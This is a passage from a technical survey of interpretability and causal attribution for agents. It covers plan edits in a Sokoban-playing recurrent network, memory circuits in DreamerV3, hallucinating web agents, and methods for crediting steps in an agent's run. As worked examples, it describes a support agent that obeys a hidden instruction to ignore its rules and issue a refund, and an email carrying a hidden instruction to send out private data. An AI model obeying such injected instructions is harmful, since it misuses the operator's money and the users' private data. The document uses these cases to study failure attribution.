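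Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every move, which makes it a sustained intervention. They repeated the arrow edit only until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it, which makes it a windowed intervention. The success rates show that the state controls the route while the edits are being repeated, but not that a plan would last if it were written only once.

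### A harder test

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and tested similar edits on standard levels from the hardest set of a public collection. Their probe for box directions could predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

Their edit is more forceful. Adding a fixed vector raises the probe's score for a direction by a fixed amount, which may be too little if the score starts out very low. They instead raised the score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

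$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $h$ is the state at the square and $p$ is the probe's direction. With $\alpha = 30$, a score of −20 rises by 50 to 30, and a score of 35 doesn't change. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. They made a separate edit at each move they tested, changing only the square where the box or agent then stood, and checked whether the agent's action changed to match.

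| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F1, out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The averages cover 24,000 data points and the best cases 8,000. The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but editing along its direction hardly ever works, so relying on decoding alone is risky.

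Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues noticed that box edits tended to fail when the new direction led to an obvious dead end. The best-case score is meant to allow for this by counting a success if any of the three alternative directions works. But having three tries would raise the score anyway. If each try succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one would succeed in 87% of cases, so a best-case score of 82.5% is no evidence for the dead-end explanation. The same calculation gives 19.8% for the agent's direction, close to the 20.7% they found.

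The fall from 98.8% to 7.1% for the agent's direction is less alarming than it looks because the two studies ran different tests. Bush and colleagues intervened along a whole route, at every move, in levels with a second route available. The harder test changed one square at one moment, in levels where walking elsewhere would often make no sense. Bush and colleagues also suspect that the network mainly plans how the boxes will move and fits its own walking around that. If so, changing only the walking conflicts with the rest of the plan.

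These schedules are defined in moves, but the tick at which an edit is made also matters. An edit before the first tick has three ticks to spread or fade before the agent acts, while an edit after the third may come too late to affect the current move. A replication would need to fix both the move and the tick of each edit.

The most informative result for long runs is that when Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues stopped editing the DRC, in most cases it formed a better plan and followed that instead. Like Huginn, the DRC can probably rebuild what an edit removed because it keeps receiving its input. The unedited squares also still held parts of the old plan.

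The network doesn't always replace a poor plan, though. Bush and colleagues opened a shorter route partway through a few levels by removing a wall. In three of their five examples the plan changed to use the shorter route, and in the other two the agent kept to the longer one.

### How the network builds its plan

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing where it came from. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the network's channels directly instead of using probes. Of the 96 channels across the three layers, 20 represent box moves and 10 represent agent moves, each in a single direction, and another 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. If a "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, the agent will push a box right when the box gets there.

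The plan grows through the network's kernels, the small grids of weights that let activity at one square affect the squares nearby:

1. Kernels that read the board switch on path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Plan-extension kernels pass the activity on to the next square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels for turning are weaker than those for going straight, so the network turns mainly when it can't continue.
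3. Walls and other obstacles add negative activity, which stops the extension.
4. The same kernels carry negative activity back along a path, which erases a route that has run into trouble.
5. Where two routes compete for a square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one remains.

Short routes usually win because their pieces join up sooner. The network doesn't seem to count steps.

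In one ablation, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues erased only the value that a channel had carried over, and let the network recompute the channel from the observation. Setting the channel to zero throughout would also have removed its contribution to the current computation. Erasing the carried-over values of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing those of a random 37 path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

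They also intervened on the kernels. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active, as the account predicts. Multiplying the plan-extension kernels by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. These edits change the network's dynamics rather than its state, so they act at every tick without being reapplied.

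Direct edits to the channels gave the following success rates on 10,000 moves, where any change to an intended alternative counted:

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, copied to all squares | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box moves | 86.3% |
| Agent moves | 53.2% |

The near-perfect scores at the top are the least informative because those channels hold a decision the network has already made. The box channels only slightly beat the earlier probe's best case of 82.5%. The agent channels did much better than the probe's 20.7%, and would probably have scored higher if the test had excluded moves in which the agent pushes a box, since these channels don't influence those moves.

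A badly timed edit could miss part of a plan. Two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second box's direction until the first box has passed, and the direction then moves to a short-term channel. Ablating the short-term channel for the second direction before this transfer would wrongly suggest that the network had no plan for the second box.

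The account is partial, as its authors acknowledge. They could not label 21 of the channels. The idealised kernels are averages, and many of the real ones are shifted or have one or two extra squares. The network may estimate its chances of success by counting active path squares, but this is still a guess.

Whether the process counts as "search" is also unsettled. Bush and colleagues saw the network try routes, reject them and replace them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found no sign that it scores complete plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. Given the kernels, the dispute looks partly about the meaning of the word, because pieces of routes compete square by square and nothing in the account requires a score for a whole plan.

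The main patterns recurred in four other networks. The three Sokoban studies aren't fully independent because they share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, but this is still the literature's most complete explanation of a trained agent's behaviour over many steps.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

DreamerV3 learns an explicit model of its environment. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how its memory works. A gated recurrent unit updates a hidden state $h_t$ from the previous action and the previous world state. An encoder then combines $h_t$ with the new image to produce a code $z_t$. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the world state that the policy uses to choose actions, so a reset between steps has to restore both.

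Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, looked for the circuits of parameters that store memories and act on them. The method uses gradients to choose which parameters to keep and masks out the rest. As little as 0.16% of the parameters was enough for full performance on the task. Editing the agent through these circuits changed its behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

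The small circuits appear early in training, and masking an undertrained model down to its circuit can improve it. This makes the circuits harder to interpret, because a mask can add competence as well as reveal it. The 0.16% of parameters that the mask keeps are sufficient on their own, but the intact agent may also use parameters that the mask removed. Like the whole-run lesions in Mixtral, a mask also doesn't show when during a run the parameters matter.

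### Web agents that invent page elements

The gap between these agents and ones built on language models is wide. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, argue that the usual tools rest on three assumptions that fail for such agents:

- a few components or positions carry the cause
- the clean and corrupted runs stay comparable
- everything that decides the outcome is inside the model

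Interpretability work on language-model agents has been described as almost entirely absent, although *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) applies circuit analysis to agents' memory.

The case study is about web agents that refer to things that aren't on the page. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, received a task, a summary of a live web page and a list of allowed actions. Any action not on the list counted as a hallucination. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, when it could have clicked "Shop". Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were hallucinations.

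Aghzal and colleagues first disturbed one component at a time, adding noise to single attention heads or multiplying a feed-forward layer's output by ten. Adding noise to most heads had little effect. Amplifying some layers produced invalid actions, but these were garbled strings, unlike the plausible search boxes that the model invents by itself. They conclude that no single component is responsible. This is weak evidence, because a tenfold amplification puts the network in a state it never normally reaches, and one would expect garbled output whether or not the layer mattered.

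They then scaled groups of components together, and also pushed the model's activations along a direction that a probe had learned for telling valid actions from hallucinations:

| Intervention | Hallucinations fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Triple the ten heads with the largest single effects, halve three feed-forward layers | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Triple every head in layer 22, halve feed-forward layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
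| Push along the probe's direction at layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same push, after reformatting the action list | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The third row sits awkwardly with the claim that the cause is spread out. One direction, at one layer and one point in the text, was enough to fix most of the failures. Aghzal and colleagues reply that nobody knows which components or which parts of the prompt feed that direction, which is fair. The last row is more damaging, because merely replacing a JSON list with a numbered one removed about a third of the effect. (Every success rate in the original format is a multiple of 1/41, so the test probably covered just 41 hallucinations.)

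Activation patching suggested that the action list had the most influence on the model's decision. When the experimenters corrupted the list with noise, the probability of the invented word "Search" fell to 0.325. Restoring the original activations raised it by up to 0.36, compared with at most 0.013 when they had corrupted the task description or the start of the model's answer. But the largest recovery came at layer 27, the last in the model. Patching that late gives little evidence about where the decision formed, and none about which property of the list led to it.

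A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many candidate features, did not help, because the features that best separated hallucinations from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may lack features for what agents do.

### What the tools missed across steps

Another probe distinguished hallucinations from valid actions before the model began writing. Given one of each, it scored the hallucination as more likely to be a hallucination about 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is already committed to hallucinating by then, perhaps because of earlier steps. The probe may instead be detecting pages on which nothing matches the task well. It read the model's activations at the end of the current prompt, so the result shows that the difference is present before the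 model writes in that step, but doesn't test whether earlier steps influenced it.

The experimenters made each edit to activations during one action and scored it on that action, so none of the edits shows how a change inside the model at step 2 affects step 6.

The one experiment that followed later steps changed the prompt. Aghzal and colleagues took runs that began with a valid action, deleted that action from the list and ran the agent again. The model hallucinated in only 38% of cases and found another valid action in the rest. At the next step, the altered and original runs chose the same action 28.1% of the time, and the word overlap between their pages had fallen to 0.521, where 1 means identical. They conclude that activations from one run can no longer meaningfully replace those from the other.

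That is right for patching. But the deletion forced a different first action, so different pages are to be expected afterwards, and this divergence is part of the effect an experimenter would want to measure. Rerunning the unaltered task would show how much the runs diverge without any deletion.

This agent's memory is also simpler than the discussion suggests, because the prompt contains at most the last three steps, as short lines of text. Information from step 1 can reach step 6 only through those lines or through the website. An experimenter could keep the page fixed, swap the three lines for those of another run, and measure directly how much the text of earlier steps contributes to a hallucination.

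### Is the whole run just one large graph?

Aghzal and colleagues argue against the view that existing causal tools will scale to agents if people apply them carefully, saying that such tools yield only partial insights and become intractable as causes multiply. The view deserves more consideration, because an analyst can unroll the loop between an agent and its environment like any other recurrence. Déletang and colleagues wrote this loop as four equations.

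If someone saves every context, activation, tool result and random draw, an agent's run is one large causal graph in which the text and the environment link each model call to the next. The theory of interventions doesn't limit the size of a causal model.

The first difficulty is that an intervention can change the agent's action, but the record contains only the run that happened. Suppose the agent clicks whichever of two links has the higher score, and the scores are 2.0 and 1.5. Patching either of two heads alone raises the second score by 0.3, so the agent still clicks the first link. Patching both raises it to 2.1, so the agent clicks the second link, and the saved activations no longer apply to the steps that follow. The experimenter can measure each head's effect on the score from the record, but has to run the agent on the new branch to learn what happens after the click.

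Measuring an intervention's full effect over many steps requires an environment that can respond to the altered agent's actions. In Sokoban, a few lines of code compute each response and give the same result every time. For a live website, the experimenter has only the pages returned during the original run. Replaying those pages to the altered agent measures a direct effect, with later steps held as they were, and the replay is no longer valid once the agent requests a page that the original run never visited. A copy of the website that the experimenter can restore to an earlier state would solve this.

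Testing single components at every step of a short run is feasible for a laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B has 784 attention heads, so testing each one at every step of a ten-step run takes 7,840 interventions. Each intervention requires rerunning the rest of the run, which brings the total to about 43,000 calls to the model. Testing every pair would take about 31 million interventions, and the results on backup heads suggest that pairs matter. These counts are for one run with one set of random draws. Estimating the effect of a whole step, without intervening inside the model, takes far less compute.

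Explaining each call separately and multiplying the effects avoids these reruns, but it is valid only if the text passed between the calls is their sole link and each effect holds in the context the later call receives. Suppose a change inside call 3 raises the probability that the model writes "I'll search for it" by 0.3, and that sentence raises the probability of an invented search box in call 4 by 0.5. The combined effect would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. In the web agent, however, the page also links the calls. And if a new list format can weaken a steering direction by a third, an effect measured on one page may be different on the next.

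### What the small agent has that the large one lacks

Explanations of single steps can be joined in the Sokoban network because its parts keep their meaning. A "right" channel at a given square means the same thing at tick 5 as at tick 200, and the same kernels act on it each time, so an explanation of one tick mostly applies to the next. In a language-model agent, the prompt is rebuilt at every call, so a given position may hold a button at one step and an assessment of an earlier action at the next. Researchers have not found a variable in the web agent that, like a path channel, persists from call to call and determines what the agent does several steps later.

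Size is an obvious possible explanation, since the language model has more than 5,000 times as many parameters as the DRC, which has 1.29 million. But the two agents also differ in their environments, in the layout of their inputs and in whether their memory passes through text. Testing a language-model agent on Sokoban, with a fixed prompt layout and a board the experimenter can restore, would separate these causes. If nobody could find a lasting plan variable even in that setting, the website could no longer be the explanation.

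## Which step of an agent's run changed the outcome?

The component can also be a whole step of an agent's run, such as a model call, a tool call, a retrieval or a write to memory. Researchers then have to decide what to hold fixed, because later steps may depend on the one they change.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call paid out the money, but it only carried out the decision from the step before.

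### Redrawing one step

Shah describes a run as a chain of states, actions and observations that ends in an outcome:

$$s_1 \to a_1 \to o_1 \to s_2 \to \dots \to s_n \to a_n \to o_n \to y$$

At step $k$ the model receives a state $s_k$, which contains its instructions, its tool descriptions and all messages so far. It then samples an action $a_k$ with probabilities that depend on that state. The environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a tool's result. A scoring rule gives the finished run an outcome $y$ between 0 and 1.

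The system offers five interventions:

- Resample an action, by drawing it again from the unchanged model.
- Force an action that the experimenter has chosen.
- Replace an observation, such as the order record that a tool returned.
- Edit the context, for example by deleting the hidden instruction.
- Switch to a different model from that step onwards.

After any of these, the agent decides every later step again. Its choices are random, so a single rerun could end well by luck. Shah therefore runs many continuations and reports how often they end badly, with a confidence interval.

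Attribution relies mainly on resampling, which shows how much the outcome depended on what the model happened to choose at a given step. Suppose an agent issued a wrongful refund, but decides on a refund in only 40% of redraws. Redrawing the decision lowers the chance of a wrongful refund from 1 to 0.4. Redrawing the earlier order lookup has the same effect, because the agent then makes the decision again. The size of the effect therefore can't distinguish a decisive step from an irrelevant one before it.

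Shah answers this with the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero. If the agent always follows through on its decision, redrawing the tool call changes nothing, so the rule selects the decision. *Before the Fall* uses a similar measure on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 agents doing 120 office tasks. It compares the chance of failure from a given point in a run with the chance from the start. This separates tasks that an agent can't do from runs that went wrong midway.

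The commitment rule identifies only one step, so Shah also estimates Shapley values for failures caused by several steps together. Here $v(S)$ is the chance of a bad outcome when the original actions at the steps in $S$ are held fixed and the agent resamples its actions at the other steps.

Shah tested both methods on small artificial systems with known answers. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the rule correctly identified that step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The Shapley estimates for those two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, and the estimate for a third step was about 0. The estimates summed to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

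That total fits a system in which each redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time, so both go wrong 9% of the time. Redrawing the earlier step lowers the chance of failure by 0.91, because it redraws the later step too. Redrawing only the later step lowers it by 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61. The commitment rule would select only the later step, even though both contribute equally. The Shapley values avoid this, but Shah used simulated tools throughout, so the tests mostly confirm that the arithmetic works.

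### Fresh or shared randomness

The irrelevant lookup appears to matter because each rerun uses new random draws for every later step. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, removes this artefact by reusing the original run's draws, the technique of common random numbers. Mahale defines three effects of redrawing step $k$:

- In the marginal total effect, later steps decide again with fresh random draws.
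- In the common-random-numbers total effect, later steps decide again with the original draws.
- In the direct effect, later steps repeat their original actions, whatever happens at step $k$.

Each effect is the average outcome of the reruns minus the original outcome $y$. With $a'_k$ for the redrawn action and $u_{>k}$ for the random draws behind the later steps:

$$\text{TE}_{\text{marg}}(k) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a'_k,\ u_{>k}\ \text{fresh}] - y$$
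$$\text{TE}_{\text{crn}}(k) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a'_k,\ u_{>k}\ \text{original}] - y$$
$$\text{DE}(k) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a'_k,\ a_{>k}\ \text{original}] - y$$

A chain of four steps shows how far apart these can be. Every step produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step 0 is a coin flip that nothing else uses.
- Step 1 is a retrieval, whose result is also a coin flip.
- Step 2 is another unused coin flip.
- Step 3 is a tool call, which copies the retrieval with probability $q = 0.9$ and reverses it otherwise.

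The outcome is $y = w a_1 + (1-w) a_3$ with $w = 0.5$, so the retrieval affects the outcome both directly and through the tool call. In the original run, the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the outcome is 1.

Redrawing step 0 with fresh randomness in the later steps makes the retrieval a new coin flip, so the average outcome falls to 0.5, an effect of −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval itself has the same effect. If the later steps keep their original random draws, redrawing step 0 leaves the retrieval at 1 and has no effect. Redrawing the retrieval still has an effect of −0.50, because it gives 0 half of the time and the tool call copies it.

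| Step | Marginal total effect | Total effect with common random numbers | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: unused | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2: unused | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The ties in the marginal column occur on every run of the chain. Mahale proves that steps 0 and 1 always have the same marginal effect as each other, and so do steps 2 and 3. More reruns would measure these effects more precisely, but the numbers would still be misleading.

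Holding the tool call at 1 keeps the average outcome at 0.75, so the direct effect of the retrieval is −0.25. The other −0.25 is the mediated effect, which passes through the tool call. But this split relies on a rather artificial run, because the tool call must still produce a 1 when the redrawn retrieval is 0, and the agent would do that only one time in ten. Mahale therefore treats the mediated effect as known only within bounds.

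The share of a step's effect that passes through later steps can exceed 100%. In a variant of the chain, the tool call has a negative weight in the outcome, with $y = 0.2a_1 - 0.8a_3$. The retrieval's total effect is then +0.30, its direct effect is −0.10, and its mediated effect is +0.40, or four thirds of the total. Something similar could happen if a retrieved document supports approving a loan but also leads a later check to raise a flag. Mahale leaves the share undefined in such cases and reports how many there were.

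*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates an action's effect into the part that passes through later decisions and the part that passes through the environment. In its simulated hospital case, a clinician followed an AI system's advice and the treatment failed. Overriding the advice at step 10 would have given an estimated 82% chance of success. About 46% of the override's effect came through later decisions by the clinician and the AI system, and 54% through the patient's condition.

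### A decisive step that scores zero

In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval returned 1 and the tool call turned it into 0, so the outcome was 0.5. If an experimenter redraws the retrieval but keeps the tool call's original random draw, the tool call reverses the new result too. A retrieval of 0 becomes a tool call of 1, and the outcome is still 0.5, so the retrieval's total effect in this run is exactly zero.

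Rerunning with fresh randomness doesn't reveal the retrieval's effect, because the average outcome of those reruns is also 0.5. Only the direct effect shows that the retrieval did anything. With the tool call held at 0, the average outcome falls to 0.25, an effect of −0.25. The reversal occurred in 9.74% of 20,000 simulated runs.

The two routes cancel exactly only when they have equal weight. At $w = 0.6$, the total effect in such a run would be −0.10, compared with −0.50 when the tool call copies the retrieval. Exact zeros may be rare in real agents, but misleadingly small effects could still be common.

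An effect of zero means that a different retrieval would not have changed the outcome if all later chance events had stayed the same. It doesn't show that the retrieval had no influence.

Resampling also gives an effect of zero for any step that always produces the same action. If $q$ is 1, the tool call always copies the retrieval, so redrawing it produces the original action every time, and all three of its effects are zero. Yet forcing the tool call to 0 would lower the outcome from 1 to 0.5.

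A model that makes the same mistake in every redraw will appear to have contributed nothing at that step, which seriously limits how well redraws can explain failures. Mahale recommends reporting the change rate, the share of redraws that produce a different action, alongside every effect. If that rate is zero, the experimenter has to force another action or edit the context to learn anything about the step.

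### Two rules that name different steps

Mahale compared Shah's commitment rule with a rule that selects the step with the largest common-random-numbers effect on 60 runs of the chain. The commitment rule selected the tool call every time, and the other rule selected the retrieval in 52 runs. The remaining eight were probably the runs in which the tool call reversed the retrieval, since the retrieval then scores zero and the tool call has the largest effect.

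The rules disagreed in 52 of 60 runs because the commitment rule picks the last step at which deciding again could still have changed the outcome, while the common-random-numbers rule picks the step whose own choice made the most difference. An engineer would look at the tool call to add a final check, and at the retrieval to remove the source of the problem. An attribution is therefore hard to use unless it includes the rule used to pick the step.

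The step that the commitment rule selects also depends on the number of reruns. Redrawing the tool call in the original run changes the outcome only one time in ten, so ten reruns have a 35% chance of showing no change. The rule would then select an earlier step. This could even be step 2, because that unused coin flip has the same marginal effect as the tool call.

### When the contexts diverge

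Common random numbers work well in the chain because each step chooses between only two options. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, with probabilities that depend on all the preceding text. After an intervention changes that text, the same random number can select a different token for no meaningful reason.

One common sampling method places the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and gives each a length equal to its probability. A random number then selects the token at that point on the line. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and the altered context shifts some probability from the first to the last:

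| Token | Original probability | Original interval | New probability | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.4 | 0–0.4 | 0.2 | 0–0.2 |
| check | 0.3 | 0.4–0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2–0.5 |
| wait | 0.3 | 0.7–1 | 0.5 | 0.5–1 |

The same random number selects the same token only where that token's intervals in the two runs overlap. The overlaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so the two runs agree 60% of the time. The token "check" is just as probable as before, but its interval has moved. In a long list of tokens, a small change near the beginning can shift every interval after it.

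The best possible agreement is 80%, and a method called maximal coupling achieves it. It keeps the original token as often as the new probabilities allow. In this example, it would always keep "check" and "wait", keep "refund" half of the time, and otherwise change "refund" to "wait". In general, if $p$ and $p'$ are the old and new probabilities, maximal coupling agrees with probability

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - p'_i|$$

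Mahale found that with made-up distributions over 32 tokens, maximal coupling kept about 82% of tokens, while shared random numbers kept 41%. With 100,000 tokens and a similar difference between the distributions, shared random numbers kept as few as 0.44%, while maximal coupling still kept 82%. The losses depend on how the distributions differ, and nobody has measured them for a real language model in this work. Maximal coupling also needs the probabilities from both contexts, which takes an extra pass through the model at each token.

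Even with the best coupling, a 20-token action would stay the same only about 2% of the time if every token differed this much between contexts. Real contexts will often make most of the next tokens nearly certain, so the action could change much less often.

The sampler can also attach a separate random number to every token, add it to the token's logit, and select the token with the highest total. If these numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each token is selected with exactly its usual probability. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the original numbers after changing the text. If the selected token becomes more likely relative to every alternative, this method always keeps it. In the three-token example, it would agree 75% of the time. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same technique to student writing by changing the target score in the prompt.

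All three methods produce the same probabilities in ordinary use, but they keep the original token 60%, 75% or 80% of the time, depending on the method. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe the general problem that several causal models can fit the same observed behaviour but imply different counterfactuals. An effect measured with common random numbers therefore depends partly on the sampler, so experimenters should report which one they used.

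### What a replay needs on record

A transcript isn't enough to rerun an agent from the middle. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) point out that hidden state, irreversible actions and changing outside services call for snapshots of the environment and random seeds. Mahale gives a longer list of requirements, which includes:

- the order and type of every step, with its inputs and outputs
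- a fixed rule for scoring the outcome that doesn't call a model
- random draws that depend only on the run, the step and the number of the repetition
- the token probabilities at the time of each draw
- the versions of the model, software and hardware
- a label on each tool that says whether repeating its action is safe
- any outside information that a tool read, and when it read it

Each random draw should be tied to its place in the run so that the rerun uses the same random numbers as the original. If a program takes its random numbers from a single stream and the altered run generates one extra token at step 4, every later draw shifts by one place, and the rerun uses different random numbers without any warning. Tying draws to their places takes no extra work at the design stage, but nobody can add it to a finished run. Maximal coupling can't work without the token probabilities, which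 take more resources to record than any other item.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always selects the most probable token, doesn't guarantee an exact replay. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, because servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes the arithmetic. An experimenter should therefore first replay the run without any intervention, and later disregard any effect smaller than the differences between that replay and the original run.

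The list is a response to the European Union's AI Act, which will require automatic logging for high-risk systems from December 2027. According to Mahale, the Act sets no minimum log content for credit scoring. Mahale also planned to test, on a live pipeline that makes regulated decisions, whether signals from monitoring tools, such as a step's duration or output length, match the step's causal effect. No pipeline was available, so Mahale published the plan without running the test. It is still unknown how often decisive steps score zero in real agents.

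### Replaying failures of current agents

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, rerun current language-model agents in a simulated retailer's back office, which they can restore exactly to its state before any step. A second model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent continues from there. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after replaying the original action at the same step, each measured over five continuations.

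All 62 original runs had failed, and Canale and Soulis had selected them because the agent rarely recovered when restarted at its first irreversible action. Yet when they replayed the original action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without these replays as a baseline, a model that chose steps at random would seem to have repaired more than a quarter of the failures. The best of the 13 models they tested raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the replayed originals.

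In one 44-step run, the agent had not sent the customer the complete email that the task required. The models proposed repairs at three different steps:

| Step | Replacement action | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
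| 43 | Send a corrected email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Step 43 was the best place for a repair, but the agent may have gone wrong earlier, since an extra lookup at step 34 also helped. Canale and Soulis note that an effective repair doesn't have to target the earliest cause. The two lookups also differ, which suggests that the measured effect depends on both the step and its replacement, though five continuations are too few to be sure.

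*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) likewise looks for the smallest change that turns a failed run into a successful one. A repair can use an action that the agent would never have chosen. This makes repairs useful for fixing confident mistakes that resampling can't detect, but it also means the result doesn't measure how much the outcome depended on the agent's own variability.

Finding a better action is also different from finding an important step. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) tested the two separately on 30 failed runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. It used a likelihood-based score to choose the step, then trial continuations to choose the best of four alternative actions there. This raised success by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action at the same step. The advantage over randomly chosen steps was 3.3 points, with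 an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. Most of the gain may therefore have come from choosing a good action, regardless of the step.

Zhang's results also show that estimating step effects reliably can take a lot of compute. With 16 continuations of each action, the confidence interval excluded zero at only 3 of 172 steps. The intervals were deliberately cautious, but the commitment rule requires this kind of interval to determine where to stop.

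### Likelihood gain without a rerun

These experiments all rerun the environment. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, avoid this by leaving the recorded run unchanged. They show the model the history one piece at a time, and after each piece they measure the probability of the action that the agent eventually took. With $C_i$ for the $i$th piece and $a_T$ for that action, the piece's score is

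$$g_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_1,\dots,C_i) - \log p(a_T \mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

For example, suppose a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund. The refund's probability rises from 1% to 2% after the customer's message, then to 60% after the agent retrieves a memory of earlier refunds that received good ratings. The gains in log probability are 0.69 for the message and 3.40 for the memory, so the memory gets most of the credit.

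The gains add up to the total rise in log probability, as Shapley values add up to a total effect. But the gains are calculated only in the order in which the pieces appeared. If two memories could each have triggered the refund, the earlier one would get nearly all the credit. If the agent writes "I will issue the refund" just before doing so, that sentence may get a large gain even though it only passes on an earlier decision.

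The method measures support for a single action, not the effect of a step on the outcome. Without the memory, the agent might still have issued the refund a few steps later for another reason, and only a rerun could reveal that. However, likelihood gain also works on actions that caused no failure, and it can explain a run on a website that no longer exists.

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs that they had constructed with Llama-3.1-70B. The results look sensible; for instance, when an email contained a hidden instruction to send out private data, the email got the highest score. In their numerical test, the top-ranked sentence matched the annotators' choice 93.75% of the time. This result is less relevant than it seems, because the test covered the ranking of sentences within a piece and not the choice of the piece.

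*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) tested which piece of the history each of two methods picks. It compared likelihood gain with leave-one-out scoring, which deletes one piece from the full history and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The table shows how often each method ranked the annotated source first.

| Scoring model | Likelihood gain | Leave-one-out |
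|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 25.9% | 45.2% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 0.1% | 32.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 6.5% | 34.3% |

Likelihood gain ranked the source in the top three 42% to 57% of the time. The 0.1% is far worse than random guessing among the roughly 40 pieces in a typical history, so some other piece must regularly have ranked first.

The test put the method at a disadvantage in two ways. Small models did the scoring in place of GPT-4.1, which had produced the runs. The benchmark also used specific questions, such as which policy justified an action or where a reservation number came from, but likelihood gain does not depend on the question.

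Annotators determined the correct answers with help from a language model, not by rerunning the agent. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of this kind, labels its more than 1,300 runs the same way. Agreement with such labels shows whether a method finds the passages that people consider responsible, which may not be the ones that changed what the agent did.

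Nobody has yet compared likelihood gain with reruns. Zhang made that comparison for a different likelihood-based score, based on how likely each action looked in hindsight. That score's median rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.019 across 37 runs, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.081.

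## What happens when an agent brings back a step that was removed?

Rerunning an agent without one of its steps can show no effect because the agent may take the same step again later. This happens often with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Each sentence in the chain of thought can serve as a component, and the whole text is a state that carries history.

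Suppose sentence 5 of a model's reasoning states that x is 12, and sentence 9 doubles 12 to get 24. If an experimenter deletes sentence 5 and keeps the rest, sentence 9 still contains the 12. If they instead cut the text at sentence 5 and let the model continue, it may work out the 12 again in sentence 6, because everything that led to it is still there. In both cases the answer stays the same, even though the model needed the 12 to reach it.

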